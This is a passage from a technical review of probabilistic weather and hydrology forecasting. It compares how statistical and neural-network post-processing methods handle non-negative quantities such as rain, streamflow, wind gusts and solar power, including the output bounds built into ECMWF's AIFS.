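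Smoothing rainfall forecasts this way would again give negative rain some probability. A Normal curve centred on zero has half its probability below zero, so a forecast with a 60% chance of a dry day would give at least a 30% chance of negative rain, and the point mass at zero would disappear. Biegert and colleagues recommend smoothing for continuous outcomes and did not test rainfall. The spikes may be weaker for rain anyway, because on a dry day the transform is a random number between zero and the forecast chance of no rain.

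### No negative rain, and no records

An isotonic forecast gives probability only to amounts in the training data, so it cannot forecast negative rain or a new record. With a single predictor, the highest amount it allows is the highest that followed an equal or lower forecast. In the five-day example, a forecast of 20 mm would lead to a prediction of 9 mm with certainty, because 9 mm followed the highest forecast in the training data.

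New records in the test period are not especially rare. If daily rainfall were independent, with no trend or seasons, the wettest day would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the data set. With 3,000 training days and 700 test days, the probability that it falls in the test period would be 700/3,700, or 19%. At Heathrow, with 1,500 training days, it would be 32%.

This failure has little effect on the CRPS. Suppose the isotonic forecast stops at 60 mm and 80 mm falls. The range from 60 to 80 mm then adds 20 mm to the day's score. Another forecast that gave a 1% chance to more than 80 mm would add $0.99^2 \times 20$, or 19.6 mm, over the same range. Averaged over 700 days, the difference of 0.4 mm is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The inability to forecast records therefore probably explains little of the isotonic method's shortfall on amounts. The unused ensemble spread, or the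 scarcity of days with high forecasts, is a likelier cause. The difference between no chance and a 1% chance of more than 80 mm still matters a great deal to someone designing a drain.

A forecast that can exceed past amounts may still give heavy rain the wrong probability. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) used a generative neural network to turn ECMWF forecasts into samples of 24-hour rainfall. The network corrected the distribution of light rain well but gave too little probability to heavy rain. *Quantile mapping*, which replaces a forecast with the observed amount of the same rank in past records, followed the observed distribution closely even in the upper tail.

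### Parametric and distribution-free forecasts compared

Quantile mapping is also distribution-free, and it needs long records. Szabó, Gascón and Baran (2022), in *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts*, compared it with the censored gamma on ECMWF forecasts for Europe in the summer of 2016. For each place and date, the mapping used 9,000 values from similar locations and nearby dates over the previous 20 years. The censored gamma performed as well using only recent forecasts and observations, pooled within groups of similar places, so assuming a distribution family can make up for a shortage of data.

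Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison on three-hour rainfall in the south of France in *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts*. They trained on three years of forecasts from a 17-member ensemble and tested on a fourth year. Their distribution-free method, a *quantile regression forest*, uses many decision trees to find past days similar to the present one and forecasts a weighted mixture of the outcomes on those days. Like the isotonic method, it cannot forecast more than the largest amount in its training data. Pic and colleagues also fitted parametric tails to the forest's forecasts and trained a neural network to output the parameters of a named family directly.

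The two distribution families were the censored, shifted gamma and a Normal truncated at zero with a separate point mass for dry periods. The table gives the reduction in CRPS relative to the raw ensemble and the share of grid points where a statistical test detected no miscalibration.

| Forecast | Reduction in CRPS, whole region | Reduction without sea and edges | Grid points that passed the calibration test |
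|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 23.5% | 23.6% | 93% |
| Forest with truncated Normal tail | 22.7% | 22.7% | 94% |
| Forest with gamma tail | 23.2% | 23.3% | 93% |
| Network, truncated Normal | 22.3% | 24.3% | 74% |
| Network, gamma | 22.4% | 24.5% | 77% |

Only 6% of grid points passed the test with the raw ensemble. The forest was calibrated almost everywhere, but the network was not well calibrated in the wettest areas, possibly because it had only three years of training data, as Pic and colleagues suspect. Neither approach had a clear advantage in CRPS. The two differ in more than the shape of their forecasts, since the network pools information across the whole map and the forest treats each grid point separately. The forest also has to store its training outcomes, which takes about 15 billion numbers, compared with one million for the network.

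The two network rows show the effect of shape, because they differ only in the distribution family. The Normal distribution's CRPS was almost as good as the gamma's when the network learned its parameters with a cut and a point mass at zero already in place. But for amounts above 20 mm in three hours, which occur about once in a thousand cases, the gamma network was clearly the best at telling dangerous periods from harmless ones, while the raw ensemble did no better than guessing. Adding a tail to the forest also improved its warnings at 20 mm, even though it made the CRPS slightly worse. For these warnings, the truncated Normal tail did marginally better than the gamma tail, so the gamma's advantage did not hold for both methods.

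The parametric forecasts did worst where it almost never rained. Over part of the Mediterranean, all members of the raw ensemble often forecast zero and were right, which gives a perfect CRPS of zero. The censored gamma can match that score only if the ratio of its shift to its scale is infinite, and the truncated Normal only if its point mass is exactly 1. The network never produced either, so its forecasts always left some probability for rain and scored worse than the raw ensemble.

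## Negative rain in machine-learned weather models

Physical weather models do not forecast negative rain, but some of the neural networks that now rival them do. Developers can set the negative values to zero after the network produces them, or build a lower bound of zero into the network before training. ECMWF has done both with its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and the choice affected small positive amounts as well as negative ones.

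AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and forecasts the state six hours ahead, on a grid with a spacing of about 0.25 degrees. For longer lead times, it takes its own forecasts as input. ECMWF ran a pre-operational version from October 2023 and made the model operational in February 2025. The main model, AIFS Single, gives one number for each quantity, place and time. It has no predictive distribution, so the Normal distribution is relevant only to how ECMWF trained it.

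Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS Single 1.1.0* that the pre-operational version of AIFS often forecast negative rain. In their example, a one-day forecast from 1 June 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast did too. FuXi, another machine-learned model, showed no negative rain because its developers clip the output. But all three models forecast too much light rain, so clipping did not fix that problem in FuXi. The pre-operational AIFS also forecast convective rain, which falls from showers and thunderstorms, separately from total rain. It often forecast more convective rain than total rain, even though the total includes convective rain.

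### What squared error assumes

ECMWF trained AIFS Single to minimise squared error, which is equivalent to assuming Normal errors with a fixed variance. When $\sigma$ is fixed, the log score of a Normal forecast is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so the same $\mu$ minimises both. AIFS gives each variable its own weight in the loss, which amounts to assuming a different fixed variance for each. For rain, the assumed variance is the same in the Sahara as under a tropical storm. In *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty*, Li (2026) rejects least squares for a streamflow model because it implies Normal errors, which have no lower bound.

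Even with this assumption, a perfect network trained on squared error would never forecast negative rain. The average squared error is smallest when the forecast is the mean of the conditional distribution, and the mean of a quantity that is never negative cannot be negative. But a real network makes errors, and at a dry place a forecast of −0.1 mm has the same squared error as one of 0.1 mm. Training therefore moves the outputs towards zero from both sides, and they end up scattered around it.

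If a network's outputs at dry places scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, clipping the negative values to zero still leaves half of those places with drizzle, averaging 0.08 mm. A training loss that treated every output at or below zero as a correct forecast of no rain would allow the network to centre these outputs on −0.3 mm. With the same scatter, only about one dry place in 740 would then have drizzle.

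### Bounds inside the network

The 2025 version of AIFS works this way. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a final layer that applies one of three functions to the network's raw output.

- For rain, runoff, humidity, the total water in the air column and solar radiation, the layer applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, which replaces negative values with zero.
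- For total cloud cover and soil moisture, it applies HardTanh, which replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
- For convective rain and snowfall, it treats the raw output as a fraction of total rain. The formula for convective rain is

$$\text{convective rain} = \mathrm{HardTanh}(x)\times\text{total rain}.$$

If total rain is 4 mm, a raw output of 0.3 gives 1.2 mm of convective rain, and a raw output of 1.2 gives 4 mm. Low, medium and high cloud are fractions of total cloud cover in the same way. The layer works on normalised values, and the usual normalisation subtracts the mean, which would move "no rain" away from zero. For the variables with a ReLU, ECMWF therefore divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

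ReLU is the same function as clipping at zero, but it is applied during training, before the error is computed. For a dry place with raw output $x$, the squared error is $x^2$ without the bound and $\max(0,x)^2$ with it. With the bound, the error is zero for every negative $x$, so the network no longer has to output exactly zero. Moldovan and colleagues describe training without the bound as having a "gradient ambiguity" at zero rain, and credit its removal for the reduction in drizzle.

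They also removed the trained network's final layer and found that the raw values were strongly negative in very dry regions such as the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The negative values had come to represent "no rain", and their size seems to reflect how far a place is from having any. The loss is the same for a raw value of −3 as for −0.1, so this pattern is presumably a side effect of what the network learned at places where the error was not zero. Training a censored Normal model, by contrast, would favour the more negative value, because the likelihood of a dry day keeps rising as $\mu$ falls.

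ReLU is flat below zero. If the raw output is negative at a place where it rained, the error is large but its gradient is zero, so that place does not help correct the network. Moldovan and colleagues plan to test variants of ReLU that keep a small slope below zero.

### Retraining without the rain bound

The new version also had more training data, more variables and a different training schedule, any of which could have improved its rain forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues therefore retrained it without the bound on total rain and compared the results for June to August 2023. They used SEEPS, a score based on whether the forecast and the observation fall into the same category of dry, light rain or heavy rain. Without the bound, the new model did about as well as the old one, so the bound accounts for most of the improvement in rain forecasts.

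That gain reached 12% at short lead times, the largest for any variable, compared with 4–6% overall. In SEEPS, the new version was about a day ahead of both the old version and ECMWF's physical model, so its four-day rain forecast was roughly as good as their three-day forecasts. For winds, temperatures and pressures higher in the atmosphere, most of the improvement came from the additional training data.

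The retraining is good evidence for building the bound into the model rather than clipping its output. Clipping would have changed only the unbounded model's negative values, which a categorical score already counts as dry, so the difference in skill must come from places where the unbounded model forecast a positive amount and the bounded model forecast a different one. But the test covered only one season and one network.

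### Too little heavy rain

Moldovan and colleagues also counted how often 24-hour rainfall exceeded various thresholds in the forecasts and at weather stations. The old version of AIFS forecast amounts below 1 mm far too often. The new version still forecast them too often, but only slightly. Both versions forecast amounts above 10 mm too rarely, and ECMWF's physical model was better at predicting when such amounts would occur. Between 1 and 10 mm, the new AIFS was clearly better than the physical model.

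Moldovan and colleagues attribute the shortage of heavy rain to squared error and to the model's grid, which is coarser than the physical model's 0.1-degree grid. If 20 mm will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability, a forecast of 10 mm in both has the smallest expected squared error, even though one town is certain to get 20 mm. This becomes more common at longer lead times, when the positions of storms are less certain. A bound at zero does not correct it. The model can still forecast very large amounts when its inputs indicate them clearly enough. Two days before floods in Queensland in February 2025, it forecast more than 300 mm in 24 hours in some areas.

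Cloud cover, which is bounded on both sides, has the same problem. The sky is usually either nearly clear or overcast, so observed cloud cover has peaks at both ends of its range. HardTanh keeps all the AIFS forecasts between 0 and 1, but too many are in the middle.

### The ensemble version

ECMWF also runs an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which it trains with a loss based on the CRPS. That loss doesn't assume Normal errors, yet version 1 sometimes forecast small amounts of spurious rain. Squared error therefore cannot be the only cause of drizzle. A network with unbounded output has trouble producing exact zeros under other losses too.

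Version 2, released in May 2026, has the same bounds as AIFS Single. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that these bounds reduce the spurious small amounts, but they give no figures. The upgrade also changed the loss function and the connections within the network. Forecasts from version 2 of AIFS Single are somewhat less smooth than before, which might help with heavy rain, but the paper reports no rain scores.

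### Other ways to impose a bound

Google's WeatherNext 3 produces a 64-member ensemble forecast for 15 days ahead in six-hour steps, feeding most of its output back into the network up to 59 times. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, noticed that values at some grid points became increasingly unrealistic during a forecast. They traced this to bounded variables, particularly cloud cover, that had drifted outside the range of the training data. A cloud cover of 1.05 is a small error, but the network was not trained on such values and may respond with a larger error.

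Rasp and colleagues stopped the problem by clipping cloud cover to between 0 and 1, and humidity, solar radiation and rain to zero or above, at every step before feeding the values back into the model. They don't clip during training, so their network, unlike AIFS, is still penalized there for predicting values below zero at dry places. WeatherNext 3 nevertheless improved most on its predecessor around the threshold between rain and no rain. They credit its better rain forecasts to new training data derived from satellite radar, so bounds are not the only way to improve forecasts of light rain.

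FourCastNet 3, an ensemble model led by Nvidia, enforces the bound inside the network, as AIFS does, but with a smooth curve instead of ReLU. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) apply this curve to what they call the "water channels". ReLU has a corner at zero, which can put sharp edges on a map where the underlying field is smooth. These edges act as fine-scale noise, which the smooth curve reduces. Such noise matters because the model is meant to stay stable for 60 days.

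Hapi, a model from Argonne National Laboratory, forecasts river discharge, runoff, snow and soil wetness across the contiguous United States up to three days ahead. In its data, 35% of discharge values and 78% of snow values are exactly zero. Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026), in *Hapi*, set every value below a small cutoff to zero, which removes tiny positive values as well as negative ones. The cutoff is half the smallest non-zero value in the training data. If the smallest recorded amount of snow were 0.02 mm, a forecast of 0.008 mm would become zero and one of 0.015 mm would stay as it is. AIFS instead relies on training to remove tiny positive values.

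Hapi applies the rule only to values that go back into the network, both in training and in use. The error at the last step is computed from the raw output, so the rule doesn't make its gradient zero there, but the last step can still produce a negative value. Soil wetness lies between 0 and 1 and is never exactly 1 in the data, so Zhang and colleagues clip values above 1 but do not snap high values up to 1.

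The fourth approach changes the quantity that the network forecasts. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) forecasts weekly rain and temperature up to four weeks ahead. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion models that turns random noise into samples in a series of steps. The network works with the square root of rain, and the result is squared to give the forecast. Taking the square root shrinks large amounts more than small ones, so 100 mm a day becomes 10 and 4 mm becomes 2.

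Squaring a model's raw output prevents negative rain, but squaring alone would turn a raw value of −0.5 into 0.25 mm of rain. Fahad and Singh therefore add a clamp at zero. If the clamp comes before the squaring, negative raw values give zero rain.

They also tried forecasting the error of a physical model's rain forecast, as they do for temperature. When the physical model puts a band of rain in the wrong place, its error is positive where the rain fell and negative where the model predicted it. The errors are therefore not bounded at zero, and the negative ones have no real square root. This version had a worse CRPS in the validation year, most of all for heavy rain, so they dropped it.

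### Streamflow with a bound in the probability model

All these methods restrict the values a network can produce. Li instead builds non-negativity into a probability model and also uses the model to improve the upper tail, which clipping does not change.

Li's model describes streamflow as a sum of non-negative patterns, each multiplied by an amplitude that depends on the weather. Each amplitude is a Normal variable with its negative values replaced by zero, so a pattern can be absent. Li fits several versions that differ in how widely the outcomes vary around this sum, then combines the features that each version estimates best.

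The features are *L-moments*, which are weighted averages of the quantile function $Q(u)$:

$$L_r = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,P_{r-1}(2u-1)\,du,$$

where $P_0, P_1, \dots$ are the Legendre polynomials, a standard family that starts with $P_0(x)=1$ and $P_1(x)=x$. $L_1$ is the mean. $L_2$ gives high quantiles positive weight and low quantiles negative weight, so it measures spread, and the later ones describe skewness and finer details. For each L-moment, Li chooses the version that did best on held-out data, then rebuilds a quantile function from the first eight. The rebuilt curve can dip below zero or slope downwards in places, so even this method ends by clipping the quantiles and sorting them.

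The bound affects the upper tail by influencing which version is chosen. In an exponential distribution with mean 2, the 0.01 quantile is 0.02 and the 0.99 quantile is 9.21, so a 20% error moves the low quantile by 0.004 and the high one by 1.84. The L-moments weight both ends equally, so errors in the upper tail largely determine which version has the best L-moments.

In simulations, this combination's errors at the 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles were 17–22% smaller than those of the best single version. Every version already respected the bound, so the improvement came from combining them.

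### The bound and the external mean

Li then tested the method on daily streamflow in farming areas of Iowa. The data cover 42 river catchments from 1981 to 2023, divided into 90-day seasons. The four inputs summarize the region's rain, dry days and sunshine during the season, and its rain over the previous 90 days. The model therefore gives the distribution of daily flow for a season whose weather is already known. Li fitted it on data up to 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 to 2023.

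The baseline was a Gaussian process, a standard method with Normal predictive distributions, with its forecasts clipped at zero. Li ran the non-negative method in two forms, one that selects L-moments and one that selects their ratios to $L_2$. Li ran each form once with its own mean and once with a mean from GEOGLOWS, a separate simulation of river flow. The table gives results for the 35 catchments that could be matched to GEOGLOWS. If a forecast is calibrated, about 5% of outcomes should fall on each side of the 90% interval and about 0.5% on each side of the 99% interval, or fewer on the low side where zero flow is common.

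| Forecast | Below 90% interval | Above 90% interval | 90% interval score | Below 99% interval | Above 99% interval | 99% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped Normal, own mean | 5.0% | 11.8% | 5.30 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 27.1 |
| L-moments, own mean | 15.6% | 3.8% | 5.35 | 14.3% | 1.5% | 23.3 |
| L-moments, GEOGLOWS mean | 2.1% | 4.9% | 4.43 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 18.1 |
| Ratios, own mean | 29.4% | 5.4% | 5.50 | 15.5% | 2.7% | 24.9 |
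| Ratios, GEOGLOWS mean | 2.5% | 7.3% | 4.53 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 21.9 |

When each used its own mean, the two non-negative forecasts had interval scores 1% and 4% worse than the clipped Normal forecast at the 90% level and 14% and 8% better at the 99% level. Far fewer flows rose above their intervals, but many more fell below them. The clipped forecast had an advantage on the low side because no flow can fall below an interval that starts at zero. The non-negative forecasts' intervals often started above zero, and the flow dropped below them in dry spells.

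The GEOGLOWS mean corrected most of this, cutting the misses on the low side by 86–91% and the interval scores by 12–23%. Misses on the high side stayed the same or rose. The better coverage of high flows therefore comes from the non-negative method, while the better coverage of low flows comes from the external mean. GEOGLOWS follows runoff through the river network over time, so it contains information about individual days that four seasonal summaries cannot provide.

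Li's forecasts with the GEOGLOWS mean beat the clipped Normal forecast by 15–33% in interval score. This overstates the value of the bound because the clipped forecast did not use that mean. The comparison without GEOGLOWS does not isolate the bound either, because the two methods also differ in how spread and skewness can change with the flow. ECMWF fitted its rain model without the bound, but Li did not do the same for flow, or centre a clipped Normal forecast on GEOGLOWS.

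## Wind gusts: one neural network with three kinds of output

Li's streamflow test could not isolate the effect of a forecast's shape, but Schulz and Lerch (2021) came closer in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*. They forecast gusts in Germany using one basic neural network with three forms of output, none of which allows a negative gust: a logistic distribution truncated at zero, a smooth quantile function and a histogram.

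A gust here is the highest wind speed within an hour. Schulz and Lerch treat gusts as strictly positive, so the forecast distribution needs no point mass at zero, unlike one for rain.

### The data and the shared network

The raw forecasts came from the German weather service's 20-member ensemble, which had a grid spacing of 2.8 km. Schulz and Lerch took the runs that started at midnight UTC and used the forecasts for every hour up to 21 hours ahead at 175 weather stations. They trained the networks on data from December 2010 through 2014, used 2015 to choose settings and tested on 2016, which gave about 1.4 million test cases.

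The network's inputs include the ensemble's gust forecasts, the ensemble means of other weather variables such as temperature and solar radiation, the day of the year, and the station's location and past forecast bias. The network also learns ten numbers for each station to represent local conditions, so a single network can serve all 175 stations. It has two hidden layers. Schulz and Lerch used a separate network for each lead time, trained it ten times from random starting values, and combined the results.

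### A truncated logistic distribution

The logistic distribution has a location $\mu$ and a scale $\sigma$, and its cumulative distribution function is

$$F(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}}.$$

Truncation at zero gives

$$F_0(z) = \frac{F(z)-F(0)}{1-F(0)} \quad \text{for } z>0.$$

The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the Normal. In the test, this network's central 90.5% intervals were 5.05 m/s wide on average. With an interval of that width centred on 6 m/s, the probability of a gust above 12 m/s before truncation is one in 1,200 for a logistic forecast and one in 27,000 for a Normal one. These are also the probabilities of a value below zero, because both distributions are symmetric, so truncation hardly changes either forecast. In a calm hour, with a centre of 2 m/s and the same width, about 9% of each distribution would lie below zero.

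The network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and training minimises the CRPS, which has an exact formula for this distribution. Dividing by $1-F(0)$ caused numerical problems, because it approaches zero when $\mu$ is far below zero. Schulz and Lerch therefore passed $\mu$ through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which is always positive and so keeps $1-F(0)$ at one half or more. This also rules out shapes close to an exponential distribution, which a truncated logistic distribution takes only when $\mu$ is far below zero. Schulz and Lerch saw no effect on performance, and noted that negative values of $\mu$ tend to occur only for weak gusts.

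### A quantile function made of Bernstein polynomials

The second network assumes no named family. It outputs the coefficients $\alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_d$ of a quantile function

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_{l=0}^{d}\alpha_l B_{l,d}(\tau), \qquad B_{l,d}(\tau)=\binom{d}{l}\tau^l(1-\tau)^{d-l}.$$

The functions $B_{l,d}$ are the Bernstein polynomials of degree $d$. They are nonnegative and add up to 1 at every $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so each quantile is a weighted average of the coefficients and cannot be negative if no coefficient is. The quantiles also never decrease as $\tau$ increases, provided the coefficients never decrease. The network meets both conditions by outputting the first coefficient and the increase from each coefficient to the next, using a softplus function to make them all positive.

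With degree 2, suppose the network outputs 2, 3 and 9. The coefficients are then 2, 5 and 14 m/s, and the quantile function is

$$Q(\tau)=2(1-\tau)^2+5\cdot 2\tau(1-\tau)+14\tau^2 = 2+6\tau+6\tau^2.$$

| Level $\tau$ | Weight on 2 | Weight on 5 | Weight on 14 | Quantile (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 12.26 |
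| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

The mean of such a forecast is the average of its coefficients, here 7 m/s. It is above the median of 6.5 m/s, so the forecast is skewed upwards. If the middle coefficient were 8, the forecast would be uniform between 2 and 14 m/s. If it were 1, the coefficients would be out of order, and the 0.05 quantile would be 1.94 m/s, below the intended minimum of 2 m/s.

The forecast has a hard upper limit at its last coefficient, and its tail is short. In the example, the 0.99 quantile is 13.82 m/s, so the top 1% of the probability lies within 0.18 m/s of the limit. But the limit changes with each forecast, so this network can forecast a record gust, unlike a forest or an isotonic regression.

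Schulz and Lerch used degree 12, which gives 13 coefficients, after finding it better calibrated than degree 8 on the 2015 data. The CRPS has no convenient formula for this form, so training minimises the pinball loss averaged over the levels 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. For a gust of 9 m/s, the example has a loss of 0.63 at level 0.1, 1.25 at level 0.5 and 0.33 at level 0.9. Twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels is the CRPS, so the Bernstein and logistic networks have nearly the same training objective.

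### A histogram with fixed bins

The third network divides the range of gusts into 20 bins and outputs a probability for each. Within a bin the density is constant. If bin $k$ runs from $b_{k-1}$ to $b_k$ and has probability $p_k$, then

$$f(y)=\frac{p_k}{b_k-b_{k-1}} \quad \text{for } b_{k-1}\le y<b_k.$$

A softmax function makes the probabilities positive and scales them to sum to one. The bin edges are the same for every forecast. To choose them, Schulz and Lerch began with one bin for each distinct value in the training data and repeatedly merged the bin with the fewest observations into its smaller neighbour. They limited the width of the first bin to 2 m/s, the last to 7 m/s and the others to 5 m/s. Because the bins come from recorded gusts, none of them covers negative speeds. Equal bins of 0.5 m/s had led to physically inconsistent forecasts.

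Training minimises the log score,

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=\log(b_k-b_{k-1})-\log p_k.$$

The network cannot change the first term, so only $-\log p_k$ matters, which is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If a gust falls in a bin with probability 0.35, the loss is 1.05 wherever the other 65% lies. The CRPS would be lower if that 65% were in neighbouring bins than if it were far away. The histogram network therefore differs from the other two in its training objective as well as its shape. Training the logistic network with the log score worked about as well as training it with the CRPS, which suggests that the objective matters little. However, Schulz and Lerch report no such check for the histogram.

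They combined the ten histogram networks by averaging quantiles. If one network put all its probability between 4 and 6 m/s and another put all of its probability between 8 and 10, the combined forecast would lie between 6 and 8. Averaging the probabilities would instead leave two separate blocks and a much wider forecast. Quantile averaging also gives the final histogram many more bins than the original 20.

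### Scores on German stations in 2016

Schulz and Lerch compared the networks with five other corrections. Three used only the ensemble's gust forecasts: ensemble model output statistics with a truncated logistic distribution, a method that shifts and stretches each ensemble member, and isotonic regression. The other two also used other weather variables: a boosted version of the truncated logistic model, which selects predictors step by step, and a quantile regression forest.

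The intervals have a stated probability of 19/21, or 90.5%, which is how often the range of a 20-member ensemble should contain the outcome.

| Method | Form of forecast | Further weather variables | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage | Mean width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 20 members | no | 1.33 | 47.9% | 2.85 |
| Output statistics | truncated logistic | no | 0.95 | 92.5% | 5.94 |
| Adjusted members | 20 members | no | 0.97 | 90.8% | 6.10 |
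| Isotonic regression | distribution-free | no | 0.98 | 84.0% | 4.72 |
| Boosted output statistics | truncated logistic | yes | 0.88 | 91.0% | 5.24 |
| Forest | distribution-free | yes | 0.87 | 91.4% | 5.41 |
| Network | truncated logistic | yes | 0.84 | 91.5% | 5.05 |
| Network | Bernstein quantiles | yes | 0.84 | 90.4% | 4.94 |
| Network | histogram | yes | 0.86 | 90.2% | 5.07 |

Changing the network's output changed the CRPS by at most 0.02 m/s, or about 2%. In the table, the CRPS for the same truncated logistic distribution falls from 0.95 to 0.88 with the further weather variables and to 0.84 with the network, a total improvement of 12%. The boosted model also had the further variables, so they do not fully explain the last step. The network can learn nonlinear relationships and pools data from all stations, whereas the boosted model is linear and fits each station separately.

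The distribution-free methods improved in much the same way. The shape of the forecast distribution made a difference of 0.03 m/s or less among the corrections that used only gust forecasts, and 0.01 m/s between the boosted model and the forest.

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical Postprocessing of Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts using Machine Learning*, Schulz (2023) tested the differences for each combination of station and lead time. The logistic network was significantly better than the Bernstein network in 1.8% of cases and significantly worse in 1.0%. These figures replace much higher ones in the 2021 preprint. Both networks were significantly better than the histogram in more than 40% of cases and almost never significantly worse. The logistic network had the best CRPS at 97 stations, the Bernstein network at 64 and the histogram at one. The forest or the boosted model was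 best at the remaining 13, most of them in mountains or near the coast.

The logistic and Bernstein networks differed slightly more in interval coverage and width than in CRPS. The Bernstein intervals were 2% narrower, and their coverage was closer to 90.5%.

### Very light and very strong gusts

A histogram of the probability integral transforms shows that all three truncated logistic methods had slightly too heavy a lower tail, so they gave too much probability to light gusts. Truncating the distribution at zero rules out negative speeds but does not make the probabilities just above zero correct.

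Schulz and Lerch also compared the methods with a simple reference forecast that uses past gusts at the same station, hour and time of year. For the chance of exceeding a very low speed, most methods, including all three networks, had worse Brier scores than this reference. Only the forest and the isotonic regression, which both reuse observed values, did not score worse. Schulz and Lerch consider such low speeds unlikely to matter in practice.

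For gusts above 25 m/s, the raw ensemble was no better than the reference. All the corrected forecasts remained better than the reference at these speeds, but their advantage shrank above 30 m/s, most of all for the forest and the boosted model.

None of the networks used an ordinary Normal distribution, so the study does not show how much worse an untruncated Normal forecast would have been. Schulz and Lerch tried a truncated Normal and a truncated extreme-value distribution in the simplest model and found only small differences from the truncated logistic. With a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 m/s, the bound would matter little except in calm hours.

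### The same inputs for both networks

The Bernstein network received all 20 gust forecasts in sorted order, while the other two networks received only the forecasts' mean and standard deviation. The Bernstein network also had smaller hidden layers, with 48 and 24 nodes instead of 64 and 32. In principle, the extra detail about the ensemble could have hidden a disadvantage of the Bernstein form.

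Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, used the same gust data but removed the difference in inputs by giving the Bernstein network the mean and standard deviation too. Its CRPS equalled the logistic network's at all three lead times: 0.79 m/s at 6 hours, 0.85 at 12 and 0.95 at 18. The Bernstein intervals were again narrower, by 2–4%. Their coverage was closer to 90.5% at 6 and 18 hours, but the logistic network's was closer at 12. Höhlein and colleagues also built networks that took all the ensemble members as input, as an unordered set. These did no better on gusts, so the details of the ensemble seem to add little beyond its mean and standard deviation.

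In their forecasts of temperature one day ahead, the difference in width between the two networks' intervals depended on the interval's level. The logistic network used the same truncated logistic distribution, in kelvin, where zero is too far away for truncation to have an effect. The 83.3% intervals had average widths of 3.28 K for the logistic network and 3.32 K for the Bernstein network. The 96.2% intervals averaged 5.48 K and 4.32 K. At that level, the logistic intervals covered 97.9% of outcomes and the Bernstein intervals 94.1%, so the logistic network's tails were too long and the Bernstein network's were too short.

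The 83.3% and 96.2% intervals come from different test years and ensemble sizes, but most of the change follows from the shapes of the distributions. Without truncation, a logistic distribution's 96.2% interval is always 1.64 times as wide as its 83.3% interval. The Bernstein form has no fixed ratio, and here its 96.2% interval was only 1.30 times as wide.

### A later test by the German weather service

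The German weather service and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared the networks with the service's own regression method, which forecasts the probability of exceeding each warning threshold, from 25 to 75 knots (about 13 to 39 m/s). Their study, *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts* (Primo, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), used 170 stations and tested the logistic and Bernstein networks on data from 2020. The two networks' Brier scores differed very little, even at high thresholds, although gusts that strong are too rare for a firm conclusion. The team then continued with only the logistic network.

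The input data again mattered more than the shape of the forecast distribution. The service's method did better in the first few hours because it used the latest gust observations. When Primo and colleagues gave the logistic network observations from the first two hours, it did slightly better than the service's method.

A second test, from July 2022 to June 2023, included a version that ignores the bound during training. It forecasts the error of the ensemble mean with an ordinary logistic distribution, adds the ensemble mean and truncates the result at zero. This made it possible to train one network for all lead times and both daily runs, with 38 times as much data, but the forecasts improved only slightly. Ignoring the bound in training did no obvious harm at warning thresholds, but the extra data may have hidden a small loss in forecast quality, and results at these thresholds don't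 show how well the method forecasts calm hours.

### Narrower intervals without a new shape

Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, narrowed intervals by changing the training loss and keeping the Normal distribution. They trained networks to forecast temperature by minimising

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+0.006\,w(F),$$

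where $w(F)$ is the width of the 96.2% interval. Across five networks, the penalty made the intervals 8–12% narrower and reduced coverage by about 2%. The CRPS improved in all five, by between 0.03% and 2.6%.

The penalised loss is no longer proper. If the outcome is Normal and the forecast has the right mean, the loss is smallest when the forecast's standard deviation is 8.3% too low. Coverage then falls from 96.2% to 94.2%, and the expected CRPS gets worse by 0.2%. The penalty would therefore produce most of the reported narrowing even in a perfect forecast. The gains in CRPS must have another source, and Baran and Mihalina suggest that the penalty leads the network to better means. In four of the five networks, coverage was already below 96.2% without the penalty, so the narrower intervals moved it further from the target.

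They did not test gusts or a second distribution, so their result does not change the comparison of shapes. But the penalty changed the widths more than switching from logistic to Bernstein output did for gusts, so small differences in width between two shapes mean little unless both networks were trained with the same loss.

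## Solar power and temperature, where the Normal distribution did well

*Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa, 2026) compared a Normal forecast of solar power, with negative values left in, to a gamma forecast with the same mean and variance. The Normal intervals had better coverage with all four of the paper's prediction models, even though solar output is never negative, which would seem to favor the gamma. The gust networks can't be used to measure the effect of ignoring a bound in this way, because none of them used an ordinary Normal distribution.

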